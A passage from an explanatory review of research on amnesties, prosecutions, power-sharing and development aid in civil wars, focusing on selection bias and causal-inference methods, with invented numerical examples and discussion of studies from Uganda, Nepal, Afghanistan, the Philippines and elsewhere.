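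The timing of an amnesty is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A government may wait to pass one until it is confident that the war is over, in which case the expectation of lasting peace led to the amnesty. Wartime offers also have a selection problem, because governments may make them when they are already winning. Daniels (2021) argues in *Stick Then Carrot* that they should, since rebels are then less likely to take the offer as a sign of weakness.

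### Immunity for grave abuses

Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the authorities must try to grant the broadest possible amnesty when an internal war ends. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes these rules, says the amnesty should not cover war crimes.

Dancy's result suggests that governments lose little by respecting that limit. Most rebels could still go home, because the crime nearly all of them have committed is rebellion itself. But the leaders who have to sign a peace deal are also the most likely to face atrocity charges, and they may refuse to sign if the amnesty excludes them.

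Dancy's finding of "no observable effect" also doesn't rule out an effect. If about a quarter of his 297 amnesties covered serious violations, he would have only about 70 to study, spread over seven decades. Governments may also grant immunity for serious violations after the most brutal wars, when both sides want protection and peace is hardest to keep. Dancy's models adjust for this selection, but only as far as his data capture the differences between wars.

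### The threat of prosecution

International courts can make a government's promise of amnesty less valuable, because a national amnesty doesn't bind them. Suppose the rebel leaders in the $100 example receive an amnesty at home but still see a 50% chance of prison abroad. They now need $55 rather than $30 to stop fighting. A deal is still possible, but it wouldn't be if the chance of prison were above 80%.

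Alyssa Prorok's 2017 study of conflicts since 2002 supports this reasoning. Active involvement by the International Criminal Court (ICC) made a conflict less likely to end, but only where leaders faced a fairly low risk of punishment at home. A leader who already expects to be executed if he loses has little more to fear from an ICC prison sentence.

Daniel Krcmaric makes a related argument about rulers in his 2020 book, *The Justice Dilemma*. Rulers who had committed atrocities used to be able to retire abroad, but since the late 1990s they have risked arrest there, so they fight longer civil wars. Krcmaric also finds that the threat of prosecution deters some leaders from committing atrocities, a benefit that the length of wars alone does not measure.

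The same threat may push some rebels towards a deal. Many rebel groups operate from bases in other countries, and Kim (2026) argues in *Crumbling Safe Havens?* that arrests abroad have made those bases less safe. Using Dancy's amnesty data for 1946 to 2014, Kim compared conflicts that ended before 1998 with later ones. The predicted chance of an amnesty for serious crimes rose from about 9% to 28% for groups with troops abroad and fell from about 18% to 6% for groups without.

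Mahamat Nouri, a Chadian rebel leader, illustrates Kim's argument. He led his group from France until French authorities arrested him in 2019 on charges related to crimes against humanity. He then sought legal guarantees from Chad's government and went home in 2022 under an agreement backed by an amnesty.

Kim's findings are compatible with Prorok's, since Kim measured whether rebels obtained an amnesty and Prorok measured whether the conflict ended. Prosecution could make rebels more eager for an amnesty while making it harder for anyone to give them one they trust. The two arguments also concern court involvement in different places, Kim's in the countries where rebels take refuge and Prorok's in the conflict itself.

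### Justice after the war

Cyanne Loyle and Benjamin Appel argued in 2017 that justice after a war can prevent another one by reducing people's motives and opportunities to fight. For example, compensating victims might reduce a motive, while trying a commander might remove someone able to organise a new rebellion. A policy could also reduce opportunities but increase motives, as might happen if the commander's followers saw his trial as revenge.

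Open Global Rights' *New trends in transitional justice*, by the team behind the TJET database, uses its data to test several of these policies in 99 countries affected by civil war. Holding ten trials for human rights violations was associated with a probability of renewed conflict about 25% lower after ten years of peace (for example, 15% rather than 20%). Compensation for victims had a weaker link with lasting peace. Neither amnesties nor truth commissions seemed to make renewed conflict less likely.

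Countries with working courts can hold more trials, and those courts may also protect people in ways that keep the peace. Many defendants in human rights trials are soldiers and police officers, whom a government could try without breaking a promise to former rebels. The result is therefore weak evidence that putting rebels on trial prevents war.

The finding on amnesties is harder to reconcile with Dancy's earlier one, especially as he belongs to the TJET team. The newer analysis may average over amnesties with different effects. In TJET as a whole, only one amnesty in nine is part of a peace agreement. If those amnesties cut the risk of renewed war from 40% to 20%, the others had no effect, and the same share held after civil wars, the average risk with an amnesty would be about 38%. Few studies could distinguish that from 40%. But Dancy had found a benefit for post-war amnesties in general,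 so the two findings may really conflict.

### Different outcomes from the same amnesty

Other disagreements may disappear if we consider each outcome separately. For example, a government might offer an amnesty to two rebel groups, one of which accepts while the other fights on for six years. Yearly battle deaths might fall from 2,000 to 300, but some of the demobilised fighters might join criminal gangs.

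| Outcome measured | Result in this invented war |
|---|---|
| Whether a rebel group stopped fighting | One of two stopped |
| Whether the war ended soon afterwards | It did not |
| Battle deaths | Down 85% |
| Homicides | Up |

Daniels's data treat each rebel group separately, so they would show a partial success here, while a study of whether the whole war ended would show no success. This may partly explain why she found benefits from wartime amnesties and Dancy did not.

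In an unpublished 2026 workshop paper, Alvarez uses TJET data on 68 countries to study amnesties that cover human rights violations. He finds that conflict deaths fell after these amnesties but homicides rose, and he attributes the rise to impunity. Dancy's finding of no pacifying effect could fit with the fall in deaths if the conflicts became smaller without ending. Homicides can also rise after a war for other reasons, such as unemployed fighters and leftover guns, but Alvarez reports no significant rise after truth commissions that excluded human rights violations.

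### When an amnesty doesn't hold

Uganda's amnesty protected ordinary fighters but did not prevent the prosecution of one commander. An act passed in 2000 offered amnesty to anyone who had rebelled since 1986, provided they stopped fighting, and thousands of members of the Lord's Resistance Army accepted. The government let the amnesty lapse in 2012 and restored it a year later. Thomas Kwoyelo, a commander in the group, applied for amnesty after the Ugandan army captured him in 2009, but prosecutors charged him instead. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2011 that he was entitled to the amnesty, but the Supreme Court allowed the trial to go ahead in 2015. In 2024, a Ugandan court sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

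A ruling like this should worry commanders much more than ordinary fighters. Suppose going home free is worth 10 to a rebel, staying in the bush is worth 6 and prison is worth 0. Before the ruling, a commander thinks there is a 10% chance that the amnesty will fail and a 90% chance that prosecutors will charge him if it does, so going home is worth 9.1 to him. If the ruling raises the chance of failure to 50%, going home is worth only 5.5, which is less than 6, so he stays. An ordinary fighter, whom prosecutors would charge only 5% of the time if the amnesty failed, still values going home at 9.75. Later amnesty offers could therefore keep attracting ordinary fighters long after commanders had stopped trusting such offers.

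Courts have also undone amnesties for former rulers. Vinjamuri (2017) describes how legal challenges in Latin America allowed trials for atrocities under the military dictatorships in Argentina and Chile. Those trials came long after the dictators had lost power, when their supporters were less able to retaliate. But leaders negotiating elsewhere could learn that an amnesty may last only while they have the power to defend it.

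Rebel leaders have fared better under amnesties than these cases suggest. Kim found that leaders who returned home under an amnesty generally escaped later punishment, while those who returned without one were often punished. But leaders probably go home only when they trust the offer, so their treatment is weak evidence of how a government would have treated those who stayed away.

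## Separating cause from selection

Governments choose where to concede and where to use force partly by how much trouble they expect. If they concede where they expect more trouble, a concession that helps can look useless. Peacekeeping presents the same selection problem, because peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases.

Suppose governments face 100 disputes, 50 hard and 50 easy. Without a concession, the risk of revolt is 40% in a hard dispute and 10% in an easy one. A concession halves the risk in both. Governments worry more about the hard disputes, so they concede in 40 of those and in only 10 of the easy ones.

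| | Hard disputes | Easy disputes | Expected revolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 40, at 20% risk | 10, at 5% risk | 8.5 out of 50 (17%) |
| No concession | 10, at 40% risk | 40, at 10% risk | 8 out of 50 (16%) |

Without concessions, 25 revolts would have broken out, so the concessions prevented 8.5. But a researcher who compared the two rows would conclude that concessions have no effect or do slight harm.

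Selection can also make concessions look more effective than they are. If governments conceded in 10 hard disputes and 40 easy ones, revolt would follow 8% of the concessions and 34% of the refusals. Concessions would then appear to cut the risk by about three quarters, when the true reduction is half.

Researchers usually deal with this by controlling for signs of danger, such as poverty or a recent war. This would work if they knew exactly which disputes were hard, because they could then compare disputes of equal difficulty. But their measures are imperfect. Suppose a measure correctly labels 80% of hard disputes and 80% of easy ones, whether or not the government conceded. Averaged over the two labels, the risk of revolt is now 15.8% with a concession and 18.4% without one. The control has corrected the direction of the estimate, but concessions seem to cut the risk by only 14%. A government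 may also have information that no dataset contains, such as a police report that a group has been buying rifles.

### Disputes that leave no record

The researcher in the example at least has a list of all 100 disputes, but real lists leave out many that governments settled or suppressed early.

Suppose the same governments had also met the demands of 50 other groups before those groups organised, and only one of them later rebelled. A list of open disputes would include that one failure and none of the 49 successes. The recorded rate of revolt after a concession would be 19% (9.5 out of 51), although the true rate across all 100 concessions would be 9.5%. The fuller list of separatist movements by Sambanis, Germann and Schädel reduces this problem, but it still cannot include groups that never formed a movement.

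Repression can also prevent disputes from appearing in the data. Imagine 200 groups with serious grievances, half of them in places where the police jail anyone who tries to organise. In those places, only ten groups dare to protest, and five of them take up arms. In the other places, 60 groups protest, and 12 of them take up arms. A dataset of protests would show rebellion after 50% of the protests under harsh repression and 20% of the others. But as a share of all 100 groups in each setting, the rates are 5% and 12%. Repression more than halved the risk of rebellion in this example, but someone looking only at protests would conclude that it more than doubled the risk.

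In *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), Emily Ritter and Courtenay Conrad argue that governments repress to prevent dissent as well as to respond to it, and that dissidents hold back when they expect repression. Researchers therefore observe only the protests and crackdowns that still occur after each side has anticipated the other.

Ritter and Conrad used rainfall to isolate changes in dissent that neither protesters nor governments had planned. Rain affects whether people go out to protest, but it should have little direct effect on whether a government wants to repress them. In data from African provinces and American states, dissent no longer had a significant effect on repression when they looked only at the changes due to rain. This casts doubt on the common finding that governments reliably answer dissent with force. But heavy rain may also keep the police indoors, and in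 farming regions it affects harvests, which could change both people's grievances and the government's revenue.

### How repression can look too effective

If governments crack down mainly where a revolt is already close, repression will seem to provoke more rebellion than it does. *Rebel Motivations and Repression* (Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr, 2022) describes a bias in the opposite direction, in which governments repress some kinds of rebels more than others, and this makes repression look better at stopping rebellion than it is.

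Their model distinguishes rebels by what they hope to gain. Some want material rewards, such as oil revenue, which the winners must divide. Others want justice, revenge or a part in making history, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. Repression raises *c*, the cost of rebelling relative to the reward, and so discourages people from joining. When the rewards are material, those who still join can expect a larger share if they win, which partly offsets this deterrent effect.

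In the model, the strongest regime a movement can overthrow has strength 1 − *c* if the movement's rewards are psychological and *e* to the power of −*c* if they are material. A higher number means a more capable movement.

| Cost of rebelling (*c*) | Psychological rewards | Material rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Raising the cost from 0.3 to 0.5 weakens a movement with psychological rewards by 0.20 and one with material rewards by 0.13. Because repression weakens the first kind more, a government that weighs the benefits of repression against its drawbacks will use more of it against that kind.

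Suppose governments raise repression to 0.5 for movements with psychological rewards and to 0.3 for those with material rewards. A researcher who didn't know the rebels' motives would compare rebel strengths of 0.50 and 0.74 and conclude that the extra repression had weakened rebels by 0.24. That is more than its true effect on either kind of movement, because movements with psychological rewards are weaker at any given level of repression.

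Even an unbiased estimate of repression's effect could mislead if researchers applied it to other conflicts. Repression is more common where it works better, so the most evidence about it comes from the conflicts where it is most effective. Researchers who combine many studies usually give more weight to precise estimates, which tend to come from those same conflicts.

Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr also find that movements with psychological rewards recover better from an early defeat, as long as a core of committed members survives. A study that stopped soon after the crackdown would miss that recovery. The result fits Rasler's finding that repression in Iran reduced protest at first but increased it later.

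These results come from a model and simulated data, so they show how the bias could arise but not how large it is in real conflicts. The model also assumes that repression makes rebelling less attractive overall, even if it angers people. That assumption may not hold when soldiers also kill people who have not rebelled.

### Colonial history as an instrument

If researchers can't measure everything a government knew about the danger of rebellion, they can look for a cause of the concession that had nothing to do with that danger. Such a cause, called an instrument, must affect the risk of rebellion only by changing the government's policy.

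In a 2016 study of 167 ethnic groups in former British and French colonies, Julian Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Lars-Erik Cederman used differences in how the two empires governed to explain which groups had a place in government at independence. They found a significant relationship between exclusion and later conflict. The method is useful because colonial officials had set up these systems of rule before the new governments could decide whom to include.

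Invented numbers can illustrate how an instrument works. Suppose 60% of groups in one empire's colonies entered government at independence and 14% of all groups there later rebelled. In the other empire's colonies, 40% entered government and 18% rebelled. If the empires affected rebellion only through inclusion, the 20-point difference in inclusion caused the four-point difference in rebellion. Inclusion must then have reduced an included group's own risk of rebelling by 4 ÷ 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

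Suppose the first empire had also left local leaders who settled disputes, and this alone reduced rebellion by two points. Inclusion would then account for only the other two points, and its estimated effect would fall from 20 points to 10. The error is five times larger in the final estimate because the calculation divides by 0.20.

A real objection is that British rule may have affected later conflict without changing who sat in the cabinet. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) points out that British officials deliberately strengthened local ethnic elites, and that powerful local elites can stop communal disputes from growing into rebellions.

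Even a perfect instrument would measure only the effect on groups that were in government solely because of which empire had ruled them, at one moment in their countries' histories. A president deciding today whether to give a hostile movement three ministries faces a different choice.

In their work on settlements after civil wars, Cammett and Malesky used another instrument, the electoral systems of neighbouring countries. Electoral systems tend to spread across borders, so a neighbour's system helps predict whether a settlement will include proportional representation. But wars, weapons and refugees also cross borders, so a neighbour's political system could affect the chance of renewed war without changing the settlement's electoral rules.

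### Modelling the concession and the war together

Another remedy doesn't need an instrument, although it relies on stronger assumptions about the statistics. Researchers estimate the government's choice and the outbreak of war in a single model:

a group gains status if X₁β₁ + ε₁ > 0,

war returns if δ × (gain in status) + X₂β₂ + ε₂ > 0.

The X terms are the measured influences, the ε terms are everything else, and δ is the effect of the concession. An ordinary model of war assumes that ε₁ and ε₂ are unrelated, while a joint model estimates the correlation between them. A positive correlation means that the unmeasured factors that lead governments to concede also make war more likely, as in the opening example.

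*Endogenizing Power-Sharing After Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Wucherpfennig 2011), a preliminary conference paper, applied this method to 91 ethnic groups whose wars had ended by 1995. Wucherpfennig found that 30 of the groups had a higher political status in the year after the war than in the year before it began. He then looked for renewed war within ten years.

In an ordinary model, a gain in status made almost no difference to the risk of renewed war, with a coefficient of −0.06 and a standard error of 0.42. In the joint model, the coefficient was −1.02, with a standard error of 0.34. For a group with a 40% chance of renewed war, a gain in status would lower that chance to about 38% under the ordinary model and about 10% under the joint model. The estimated correlation between the unmeasured factors affecting gains in status and those affecting renewed war was about 0.8, which suggests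 that groups tended to gain status where peace was most fragile.

A correction that turns no effect into a very large one deserves suspicion. The model estimates the correlation between the unmeasured factors partly by assuming that they follow a bivariate normal distribution (a two-way bell curve). It also uses variables that predict gains in status, including how long a country spent under imperial rule. Wucherpfennig found no sign that these variables affected renewed war directly, but a test on only 91 cases could easily miss such an effect.

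The measure of concessions is also broad. A group that went from deliberate discrimination to having no power counts as gaining status, and so does one whose rebels won the war. The model controls for rebel victory when it predicts renewed war, but it still estimates the effect of any rise in a group's status, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of sharing a cabinet.

Wucherpfennig's later study of executive power-sharing models a game in which the government decides whether to include a group, expecting the group to fight if it would gain more by fighting. An excluded group fights if its chance of winning outweighs the harm it would suffer by fighting. An included group fights only if its chance of winning outweighs that harm plus the value of its share of power, which depends on how far it trusts the government to keep its promise.

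Suppose fighting does a group damage equal to 20% of the value of the prize, and a place in government is worth 30% of the prize to it. If its chance of winning is below 20%, it never fights, so the government leaves it out. If its chance is between 20% and 50%, it fights only if the government excludes it, so including it can prevent a war. If its chance is above 50%, it fights either way, and the government again leaves it out. If the group trusts the government less and values its place at only 10% of the prize, inclusion can prevent war only when its chance of winning is between 20% and 30%.

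Both the weakest and the strongest groups may therefore be outside the government. A simple comparison of included and excluded groups could understate the danger of exclusion because of the weak groups, or overstate it because of the strong ones. The data broadly match the game. Where institutions placed firm limits on rulers, stronger groups were more likely to share power. Where those limits were weak, the chance of inclusion rose until the group and the government were about equal in strength, and then fell.

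Wucherpfennig applied the model to 29,734 yearly observations of groups, with 221 outbreaks of conflict. Power-sharing reduced the risk of conflict, and an ordinary model understated the reduction by almost a fifth. The result held when he left out the former British and French colonies, so it doesn't depend on the cases the colonial instrument is based on.

This result is easier to believe because the correction is modest and the sample is much larger than in the 2011 paper. But the game describes a ruler's choice badly if he excludes a group out of prejudice instead of calculation. The model also treats each group separately, although giving one group a cabinet seat may mean denying it to another. Wucherpfennig had no separate measure of what a government offered, so he used the group's share of the population to represent both its strength and the size of the concession. Bloodless coups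 also count as peace in his data.

### Tracing fifteen wars

Historical records can directly show the order of events, which statistical corrections infer from patterns across many cases. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* uses such records to examine 15 ethnic groups that were outside government when they became involved in a major civil war.

The study took its cases from the Ethnic Power Relations data. Each conflict had to begin between 1991 and 2021, reach 25 battle deaths in a year and kill at least 1,000 people in total. A rebel organisation had to recruit members of an ethnic group and claim to fight for that group. The study excluded groups that first took up arms before 1991. It included every case that met these rules, so the researchers could not pick only wars that suited the theory.

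They then looked for two steps that should come before a war if exclusion causes it through grievance. The group's members would publicly demand a remedy for their exclusion, and the government would fail to meet those demands consistently.

| Order of events | Groups |
|---|---|
| The group mobilised, and the government rejected its demands and used indiscriminate repression | Armenians in Azerbaijan, Indigenous groups in Nepal, Banyamulenge Tutsi in Zaire, Albanians in Kosovo, Fur in Sudan, Murle in South Sudan |
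| The group mobilised, and the government mixed concessions with rejection | Abkhazians in Georgia, Serbs in Bosnia, Chechens in Russia |
| Armed conflict came first and led to the exclusion | Pashtuns, Tajiks and Uzbeks in Afghanistan, Hutus in Rwanda, Lari/Bakongo in Congo-Brazzaville, Sunni Arabs in Iraq |

Nepal illustrates the first pattern. In November 1995 the government launched a police operation against left-wing radicals in districts where Indigenous groups lived. The police arrested people at random and tortured and killed some of them. This increased support for the Maoists, who began their war the next year. The police had no training in fighting insurgents and little information about who the radicals were. In Sudan and Zaire, much of the violence came from militias with ethnic hatreds of their own.

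Chechnya is an example of inconsistent policy. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, at first supported the separatist leader Dzhokhar Dudayev as an ally against the Soviet old guard. When Dudayev declared independence in 1991, Yeltsin proclaimed martial law and flew in troops. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, ordered the army to stay neutral, and the troops surrendered without a fight. Chechnya then governed itself until Russia invaded in 1994. The separatists had three years to organise, but Moscow never accepted their main demand, independence.

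The three cases of inconsistent policy support Lichbach's view that inconsistency increases dissent. But all three happened as communist states were collapsing. A collapsing government may follow contradictory policies and also be too weak to prevent a war, so the collapse could explain both the inconsistency and the war. The study mentions earlier examples from Myanmar and Iraqi Kurdistan but does not examine them in the same detail.

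State weakness may also be a common cause in the other cases where grievance came first. Seven of the nine governments had relatively little capacity to use force effectively. Other influences mattered too. According to several sources, Rwanda's government organised the Banyamulenge rebellion. In Nepal, the Maoist leaders came from the country's dominant Hindu groups.

A larger limitation is that every case ended in war. Suppose 100 excluded groups make demands, governments respond to 90 of them with indiscriminate force or inconsistent policies, and nine of those 90 rebel. All nine wars would follow such a response, even if the response made no difference. If the other ten groups rebelled at the same 10% rate, they would start one war on average, and none about a third of the time.

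Stefan Lindemann and Andreas Wimmer's 2018 study of why only some excluded groups rebel gives the argument some independent support. They compared 58 cases and found that excluded groups fought only where the state had used indiscriminate violence against their members. But their comparison doesn't remove the selection problem.

The definition of rejection also favors the theory, because it counts vague or insincere offers as rejection, and historians can rarely prove that an offer was sincere. The study acknowledges that an offer would seldom count as evidence against the theory unless the group had entered government before the war.

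### When war causes exclusion

The six cases in which conflict came first are harder to dismiss as a product of how the study chose its cases, because the theory should have worked in all 15 wars. The study also included only groups that had not fought before 1991, which should have made such reversals less common.

In Congo-Brazzaville, the Lari/Bakongo were part of President Pascal Lissouba's government when militias began fighting in the capital in 1997. They lost power when his rival captured the city that October, and many of the same fighters continued the war in 1998. A yearly dataset shows an excluded group in 1997 and a rebellion in 1998, so exclusion appears to have caused the war, even though the fighting began before the group lost power. In Afghanistan, Tajik and Uzbek forces held Kabul until the Taliban took it in 1996. They then became rebels in a war they had already been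 fighting as the government.

Measuring exclusion in the year before an outbreak, as many regressions do, doesn't solve this problem if the fighting began earlier. Controlling for past conflict only partly helps, because low-level violence may already have affected which groups coders classified as excluded.

Iraq is a more debatable case. The Sunni insurgency began in mid-2003 and the first clear signs of Sunni exclusion came in late 2004, so the study concludes that conflict caused the exclusion. But many Sunnis already feared Shia domination after the American-led invasion, and in Powell's model the expectation of losing power is enough to start a war. The study leaves out expected exclusion because almost any group fighting to keep power could claim it. This makes the theory easier to test but removes the cases that the commitment problem explains best.

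When the researchers dropped the ambiguous cases from an earlier regression, exclusion was still significantly associated with civil war, though slightly less strongly. This is reassuring, but the check was limited because the 15 cases are only about 23% of the major civil wars in the full dataset, which goes back to 1946, and the six reversed cases are about 9%. Nobody has traced most of the earlier wars in the same way.

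If 40% of those wars had also begun before the exclusion, the correction would be much larger. Removing those wars would reduce an odds ratio of 3.4, similar to the one Cederman, Wimmer and Min estimated for excluded groups, to about 2. Exclusion would still be associated with a higher risk of war, but much less strongly.

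## Experiments with aid and public services

Cabinet seats aren't assigned at random, but governments and aid agencies have used random draws to decide which villages get development grants and which young people get cash or job training. Random assignment removes the selection problem because the government's fears can't influence who gets the help. However, this help is worth far less than a share of power. Most of the experiments also took place during wars, so they measure attacks and attitudes rather than whether a new rebellion starts.

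### Services in exchange for information

Armies often spend money on local services to win civilians' "hearts and minds". *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2008) models how this might work as a three-way contest in which rebels use violence, the government combines services with force, and civilians decide whether to tell the government what they know about the rebels. Rebels who live among civilians depend on their neighbours' silence, because soldiers can arrest or kill them once somebody identifies them. Services give civilians a reason to want the government in control, and therefore to inform on the rebels.

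An invented example shows why security matters too. Suppose a tip raises the government's chance of holding a village by 20 percentage points, and the services that come with government control are worth 30 to a villager. The tip is then worth 6 to the villager. If there is a 10% chance that the rebels will find and punish the informant, and the punishment does a harm of 50, the expected harm is 5, so the villager informs. If the services were worth only 20, the tip would be worth 4 and the villager would stay silent. If there were no soldiers nearby and the chance of punishment rose to 30%, the villager would inform only if the services were worth more than 75.

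The argument also depends on the services ending if the rebels took over. Residents have more reason to inform on the rebels to keep a teacher the government pays than to keep a well that would work the same under rebel control.

Berman and his co-authors tested the model with data from Iraq on reconstruction spending and attacks against Coalition and Iraqi forces. Much of their evidence concerns a programme that let American officers pay for local projects. Blattman's *Are Iraqi hearts and minds being bought?* quotes an early draft, which covered $2.6 billion of this spending. In that draft, each extra dollar per head predicted 1.9 fewer violent incidents per 100,000 people, or one fewer incident for about every $53,000.

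Officers spent most where they expected violence, so a simple comparison of districts would have made the spending look harmful. To avoid this, Berman and his co-authors followed the same districts over time. But officers may have started projects just as an area was becoming calm enough for builders to work in, which could make the spending look more effective than it was.

The benefit came mainly from smaller projects and from the period after the "surge" of American troops began in 2007. Another $26 billion went to larger reconstruction projects, with no evidence that they reduced local violence. In a 2013 follow-up with Erin Troland, the same team found that spending reduced violence more where projects were small, troops were numerous and development experts were available. These results fit the model, but many Sunni tribes also turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq around the time of the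 surge, which could have both reduced the violence and made small projects easier to finish.

### Village grants in Afghanistan

*Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2025) had a stronger design. It studied the National Solidarity Program, Afghanistan's largest development programme, in which each village elected a council and received a grant for projects such as wells and roads. The experiment covered 500 villages in 10 districts and six provinces, according to an earlier draft, *Winning Hearts and Minds?* (2016). Half of the villages, chosen at random, entered the programme, and the other half had to wait.

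The programme reduced violence, improved economic outcomes and increased support for the government in the interior of the country, but it increased violence in villages close to the Pakistani border, where there were more foreign insurgents. Beath and his co-authors conclude that development programmes can weaken local insurgencies but may backfire against insurgents who don't need the local population's support. Fighters with money and recruits from abroad lose less when villagers turn against them, so they have less reason to avoid attacking a village that cooperates with the government.

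*Winning Hearts and Minds through Development?*, an earlier version of the study, instead reported that the programme generally improved security but had no effect in areas where violence was already high. Random assignment makes comparisons between villages in the same region fair, but it doesn't explain why the effect differed between regions. Border districts may also have had more violence to begin with, different tribes or fewer government troops. With only ten districts, researchers can't tell which of these differences mattered.

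### Projects and cash in the Philippines

KALAHI-CIDSS, a village programme in the Philippines partly funded by the World Bank, had a clearly harmful effect. It gave communities grants for small infrastructure projects. The programme began in 2003 and had reached 4,000 villages in 184 municipalities by 2009, according to the World Bank's *Do local development projects during civil conflict increase or decrease violence?*

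*Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter, 2014) uses the programme's eligibility rule, which admitted only municipalities below a poverty threshold. Municipalities just poor enough to qualify should have been much like those that narrowly missed out, so any sudden difference in violence at the threshold was probably due to the programme. For municipalities near the threshold, this method, called a regression discontinuity design, is almost as convincing as assigning the programme by lottery. It can't show what the programme did in the very poorest municipalities.

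Barely eligible municipalities had many more conflict casualties than barely ineligible ones. Insurgents started most of the additional incidents, and did so while officials and villagers were still preparing the projects. Crost and his co-authors think the insurgents were trying to sabotage the programme because its success would have weakened their support. The timing favours this explanation over looting, since there was less to steal before construction began.

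On this account, insurgents attacked because they also believed that services would win people over. Crost notes in Policy Matters that a report from RAND, an American research organisation, had warned that insurgents deliberately target such efforts.

The team's explanation changed between versions, but the main finding did not. In a 2010 version, Crost and Johnston used a bargaining model in which a project causes conflict if the government can't both protect it and credibly commit to agreements made before it starts. This is a small-scale commitment problem, because a successful project weakens the insurgents in later negotiations. The 2012 draft also considered that insurgents might want the programme's resources for themselves. In the 2010 version, the increase in casualties lasted only as long as the project and fell equally on government troops and insurgents.

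A second Philippine programme had the opposite effect. It paid poor families who sent their children to school and took them for health checks. Crost, Felter and Johnston (2016) studied an experiment that randomly assigned the programme to half of 130 villages. In the first nine months, those villages had substantially fewer conflict incidents than the others, and insurgent influence in them also fell. The difference may overstate the programme's effect, because the researchers could not rule out that insurgents had moved their activity to the villages without payments.

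One possible reason for the contrast is that cash gives insurgents less to attack. Payments go straight to families, without the building sites, public meetings and opening ceremonies of a road project. But cash did not reduce violence in Niger, according to a 2024 study by Patrick Premand and Dominic Rohner of a government programme that chose recipients at random among nearly 4,000 villages. If anything, the payments increased conflict in the short term, largely because of attacks by foreign groups such as Boko Haram. This resembles the Afghan result near the border and suggests that who the insurgents are may matter more than the form of the aid.

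The effect of aid also depends on who controls the territory. In a 2016 study of American military aid projects in Afghanistan, Renard Sexton found that aid reduced insurgent violence in districts that pro-government forces already controlled but increased it in contested ones. This suggests that governments need to control a district before they use aid there, although they often want to use aid to gain that control.

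### When attitudes and violence move separately

The hearts-and-minds theory has three steps. Aid has to change what people think of the government, people have to act on those opinions by informing on rebels or refusing to help them, and the government has to use the information well. An experiment may find an effect at one step and none at the next.

In a study published in 2020, Jason Lyall, Yang-Yang Zhou and Kosuke Imai tested the first step in Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan. They randomly assigned 2,597 young people at risk of joining the insurgency to receive job training, a cash payment, both or neither.

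| Help received | Effect on livelihoods and support |
|---|---|
| Training only | Better livelihoods, but little change in support for either side |
| Cash only | A brief rise in support for the government, then a reversal that left more support for the Taliban |
| Training and cash | More support for the government for at least eight months |

Training improved people's livelihoods without changing their loyalties, which is some evidence against the idea that poverty alone drives people to support rebels. Lyall, Zhou and Imai suggest that people use aid to judge how capable and committed each side is. People who received a single payment and then nothing may have concluded that the government couldn't or wouldn't keep helping. But they measured support through surveys, so their results can't show whether anyone joined the Taliban or informed on it.

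An experiment in Liberia came closer to measuring what potential fighters do. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) studied a programme that offered former fighters counselling, tools and supplies, and training in farming. Fourteen months after it ended, the men who had accepted the offer spent more of their time farming and less on illegal work such as unlicensed mining. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a war in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

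Some of the men had not received their supplies and were expecting a cash payment later instead. These men reduced their illegal and mercenary activities the most. They stood to lose the payment if they left for a war, while men who had already received everything could leave without losing anything. However, the organisers had not planned this comparison, and the men were choosing between jobs, not deciding whether to rebel against their own government for a political cause.

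Violence can also rise because aid has worked. India's rural employment guarantee promises households up to 100 days of paid work a year, and the government introduced it in stages, including in districts with a Maoist insurgency. Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann compared districts on either side of an eligibility threshold and found that violence rose in the short term, including attacks initiated by the police. They suggest that civilians were giving the police more information. Aditya Dasgupta, Kishore Gawande and Devesh Kapur compared districts as the programme spread and found that Maoist violence fell sharply over the long term, mainly where local governments were able to run the programme.

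These results are compatible if better information leads to more police raids at first and a weaker insurgency later. But a researcher with only a year of data would probably conclude that the programme had failed. Other short studies, including those that found harm, could also have missed a later benefit. A delayed benefit is a less convincing explanation for the Philippine grants, because insurgents, not soldiers, started most of the additional incidents.

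### What the studies add up to

Christoph Zürcher's 2017 systematic review covered 19 studies of aid during civil conflict, chosen by rules set in advance so that he couldn't just pick the ones he preferred. He concluded that aid in conflict zones was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it. Aid tended to reduce violence only where the area was already fairly secure, and to increase it where armed groups stole the aid or sabotaged the projects.

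More recent work looks more favourable. *Aid shocks and political conflict* (Graham, 2026) cites ten studies in which aid reduced conflict, five in which it increased it and two in which it had no effect. The paper wasn't intended as a systematic review, so the difference could come from how Graham chose the studies as well as from newer evidence. Neither count is much help in predicting what aid will do in a particular place, since a study of one programme in ten districts counts the same as a study of thousands of villages. The conditions that recur across several countries are more informative, and security is the most consistent of them.

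### The dispute over food aid

One of the best-known findings that aid increases conflict came from a clever but misleading method. In a 2014 paper, Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian studied American food aid to about 125 developing countries between 1971 and 2006. They used American wheat harvests as an instrument for food aid, because the United States had more surplus wheat to ship abroad after a large harvest.

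They then compared how conflict changed after large harvests in countries that regularly received food aid and in countries that rarely did. They found that food aid made civil conflict more common and longer but had no robust effect on whether a new one began. Summaries of the study often omit this distinction.

Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett objected that the result could come from unrelated trends. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem.

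| Period | American wheat harvest (million tonnes) | Conflict in regular recipients | Conflict in rare recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 10% | 8% |
| Middle | 60 | 20% | 8% |
| Late | 50 | 10% | 8% |

Harvests were larger in the middle period, and conflict rose then only in the countries that regularly received food aid. A researcher using this method would attribute the increase to food aid. But the table would look the same if the end of the Cold War had destabilised those countries for other reasons. Anything else that peaked in the middle period, such as sales of a particular car, would predict the conflict as well as harvests do.

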